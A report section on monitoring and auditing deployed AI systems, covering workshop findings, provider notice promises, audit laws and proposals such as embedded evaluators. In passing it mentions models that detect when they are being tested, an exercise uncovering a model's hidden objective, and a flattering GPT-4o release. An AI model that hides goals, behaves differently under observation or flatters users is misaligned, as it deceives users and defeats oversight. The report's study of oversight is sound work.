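In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on checking AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what participants said with material from 87 papers. The researchers use "monitoring" for any measurement of a released system, so the word covers active tests as well as passive observation. They divide it into six categories:

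- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and useful to them
- security: whether the system withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and policies
- large-scale impacts: how it affects people and society more widely

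A claim about accuracy under noise falls under functionality, but a claim about refusals could fall under security or compliance. In a large organisation, two teams might therefore each assume the other is checking the claim about refusals.

Many participants didn't know what result should count as a failure. They asked how to set a baseline for normal performance, and how far a system could deviate from it before someone had to act. One said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. An organisation that has no rule for deciding when test results contradict a claim isn't doing continuous verification, even if it runs tests every week.

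Participants also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, a common problem in hospitals and banks. Asking users is a poor substitute. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy with the system.

Companies that build on someone else's model have trouble seeing the whole system. Logs are scattered across services, and privacy duties can prevent one company from sharing them with another. Some employers don't know which systems to check, because staff use AI tools through personal accounts.

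Participants said that companies have little reason to report incidents, and that customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring tools. One described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events" and asked how to build something more lasting. Others had trouble hiring experts, without whom an organisation may test the wrong things and become overconfident. Participants also left open how often to test, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or after particular events.

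These remarks are good evidence of the obstacles practitioners face, but not of how common each obstacle is. NIST chose whom to invite to two of the workshops, nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. Rao and colleagues counted the remarks in each category, but those counts depend on who attended. They report more than 250 participants, although their attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They also don't estimate how many organisations test their systems after release, and the workshops took place a year and a half ago.

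### What providers promise their customers

In October 2026, Facchini analysed 43 passages from the public documents and terms of use of six companies for what they promise about changes to their models. Five develop models, and the sixth, Together AI, hosts models made by others. The table shows the minimum notice each company promises before it withdraws a generally available model, and what it did with a model Facchini had audited.

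| Company | Promised notice | Notice given in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No withdrawal to compare |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice only for OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers give less notice than they promise.

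Providers make these promises in documentation, not in contracts, so they can also change them whenever they like. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability. Mistral's contract promises reasonable notice before it discontinues a service, but doesn't specify how many days. Anthropic's commercial terms don't include the 60-day promise, and they allow termination on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's customers may leave if the company materially reduces what the service can do, but that right is of little use to customers who don't know that the refusal rate has changed.

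Facchini read only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms. One person coded all the passages with help from a language model, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. But Facchini has published the coding table, so anyone can compare it with the documents.

Facchini stresses that none of the notice periods covers the year between the first two audits, but notice only has to give customers enough time to test the replacement. Three months is probably enough, while three days probably isn't if people have to read the answers.

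A longer notice period wouldn't help with changes that providers don't announce. OpenAI's documentation warns that the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it doesn't give the dates of these changes. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions of their models. Only Anthropic promises unconditionally not to change them, and that promise excludes the routing, safety filters and default settings around the model.

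### When the law requires another check

A rule can require a new check on a set date, after a declared change, or after an incident. The table compares three laws and a voluntary agreement.

| Rule | Calendar | Declared change | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Bias audit no more than a year old | No trigger | No trigger |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | No fixed interval, but monitoring throughout the system's lifetime | New assessment after a substantial modification | Report to the authorities |
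| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of the developer's safety framework | Report on each new or substantially modified model | Report to the state, usually within 15 days |
| White House accord | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | No trigger | Separate request from a government task force |

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. Employers can rely on each audit for up to a year. This limit is easy to enforce because an official only has to compare two dates, but it applies whether or not the tool has changed. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, three were no longer available through the same services by early June 2026. An audit of a hiring tool built on one of those three could have stayed within the one-year limit for more than three months after the service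 stopped offering the model.

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to assess them before putting them on the market, monitor them throughout their lifetime, and assess them again after a substantial modification. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

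The required monitoring can consist of collecting data from ordinary use, so it need not include probes. If the system runs on another company's model, the company responsible for the system may not know when that model changes. As far as Facchini can tell, the Act sets no notice period for such changes. Requiring a new assessment after a modification achieves little if nobody declares the modification.

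California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that this approach trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems.

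SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on most claims about accuracy or ordinary refusals. It also doesn't require developers to retest a model they haven't changed. A developer could argue that retraining a separate safety filter, as Anthropic did for biology requests to Fable 5, doesn't substantially modify the model.

The White House accord is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of the board oversees the process.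 Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force responsible for the accord told AI companies in October to report incidents. The first deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, and the published commitments don't include a new audit when a model changes.

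The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the warning is reasonable. A buyer who learns only that an independent auditor approved a system doesn't know which safeguards the auditor tested, or whether the auditor helped design them.

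### The case for testing before release

Field tests detect a problem only after users have been exposed to it, and for the most dangerous requests, even one violation may be too many. If users send a system 10,000 harmful requests a day and an update raises the violation rate from 1% to 3%, the update causes 200 extra violations a day. In the earlier example, a checker who sent 100 probes a week took about six and a half weeks to detect such a rise, which would allow about 9,000 extra violations. With 1,000 probes a week, detection took about six days, which would allow about 1,200. The developer could have sent several hundred probes in an afternoon before releasing the update and probably avoided all of these violations.

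An auditor who works with the developer can see much more than an outsider. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor might need model weights, internal evaluations, incident reports and transcripts of attacks by the company's own testers. Such access can decide whether an audit succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues found that detectors of false answers did better when they could use a model's internal activations.

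Developers can turn off the safety filters during a test. This shows how the model itself responds to a dangerous request, and therefore what could happen if an attacker got past the filters. Someone who tests only the finished product often can't tell whether the model or a filter refused a request, so they can't judge how much protection would remain if one of them failed.

A test before release can prevent harm only if someone acts on the result. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers felt that something was off. In a hypothetical case described by Desai, an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability in a model, and the developer decides whether to restrict the release. An auditor who cannot stop a release depends on the company's willingness to listen or on being able to publish the finding.

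Some failures also arise only after an audit. No audit of Claude Sonnet 4 before August 2025 could have found the fault that sent some of its requests to the wrong servers that month. Rao and colleagues point out that most pre-release tests take place in controlled environments, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. A thorough audit of the model is therefore good evidence of what it can do without its safeguards, but weak evidence of what a particular customer's product will do six months later.

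### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could have an auditor's access and still be there when the system changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in an essay on 12 September 2026 so that outsiders could verify that AI companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

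The same access would help evaluators check claims about released systems. An evaluator who could read the company's deployment records would know when the company had retrained a filter or changed a system prompt, and could repeat the relevant tests that day. Outsiders have to infer such changes from a system's answers, often weeks later.

Critics doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise the company.

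However, Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to question staff regularly without getting to know them, but evaluators could visit for interviews or work for fixed terms instead of being based at the company permanently. Financial auditing already has a version of fixed terms in the United States, where the lead partner on a listed company's audit has to step down after five years. Nobody has yet shown that fixed terms would keep AI evaluators independent, and they would do little to reduce a company's influence over evaluators whose salaries it pays.

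Amodei's proposal would also let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to withhold information defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects political and commercial interests to decide what the company removes. Some cuts would be justified, since a report fully describing a working jailbreak could help attackers. Having an outside body review each cut would answer part of the objection.

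Even an independent evaluator with full access would have to deal with models that detect who is testing them. Chiodo therefore wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt leads Transluce, which published the study of how models respond to different users. He objects that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

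Steinhardt's objection is a strong argument against relying on monitoring alone. A checker can use probes to try a dangerous request before any user thinks of it, but still has to imagine the failure first. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, didn't cover flattery.

### Keeping evidence up to date and paying for it

Facchini proposes auditing a model again when it changes instead of on fixed dates, and requiring providers to announce those changes. Organisations would then avoid repeating audits of unchanged models and wouldn't have to wait for the next yearly audit after a change. New configuration labels appear far too often for each one to trigger an audit, so a workable rule would cover only changes that could affect the audited claim. At present, only the provider knows enough to identify those changes.

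The version record that Facchini wants in every response would help organisations notice changes themselves. It should be easy for the provider to add, since its systems already route each request to a particular model. A model name alone is not enough, because in Facchini's 2026 audits the name in every response matched the one requested, and Claude Fable 5.1's results still shifted within five weeks. A more useful record would also identify the filters, system prompt and serving software. Without attestation, customers would have to trust the provider to fill it in honestly.

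Desai describes a new service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the organisation AIUC that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Certification with regular retests like these doesn't depend on announcements.

Quarterly tests can be a reasonable choice when the checker expects only small changes. Suppose a checker can send 1,300 probes a quarter, and the violation rate rises from 1% to 3% on a random day. If the checker sends all the probes at the end of the quarter, it will almost certainly detect the rise, after an average delay of six and a half weeks. If it sends 100 probes a week instead, with the alarm set as before to allow one false alarm a year, the average delay is about the same.

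If the rate jumps to 10%, however, the weekly probes detect the change in about a week, while the quarterly test still takes six and a half weeks on average. A yearly test would take six months. But a team that meets four times a year can prepare more elaborate attacks than an automatic weekly test is likely to include.

| Proposal | What leads to a new test | What it can miss | Who would probably pay most |
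|---|---|---|---|
| Audits after changes | An announcement from the provider | Unannounced changes | The organisation that uses the model |
| Version record in every response | A new version in the record | Changes outside the record | The provider |
| Quarterly certification | The calendar | Changes between tests | The company seeking the certificate |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators' own judgement | Problems they overlook or hesitate to report | The AI company |

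The last column is partly guesswork, because none of these proposals settles who should pay. Under existing rules, the employer commissions the audit in New York City, while the AI company hires its own auditor under the White House accord. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

If every customer ran its own tests, much of the work would be duplicated. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, and after each change each one sends 300 probes and spends two minutes reading each answer. That takes ten hours per customer, or 10,000 hours in total, while one shared test would take ten hours. But a shared test can't fully replace the customers' own tests, because the instructions and tools each customer adds can change how often the model refuses.

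The cost could be divided the same way. The provider would pay for a shared test of its model by an auditor that someone else chooses, and each customer would pay for a smaller test of its own product. The shared test would still be expensive if it followed Chiodo's advice that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Google or OpenAI could afford that, but many smaller developers could not. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small companies would leave gaps in the market, and recommends matching the requirements to the risks.
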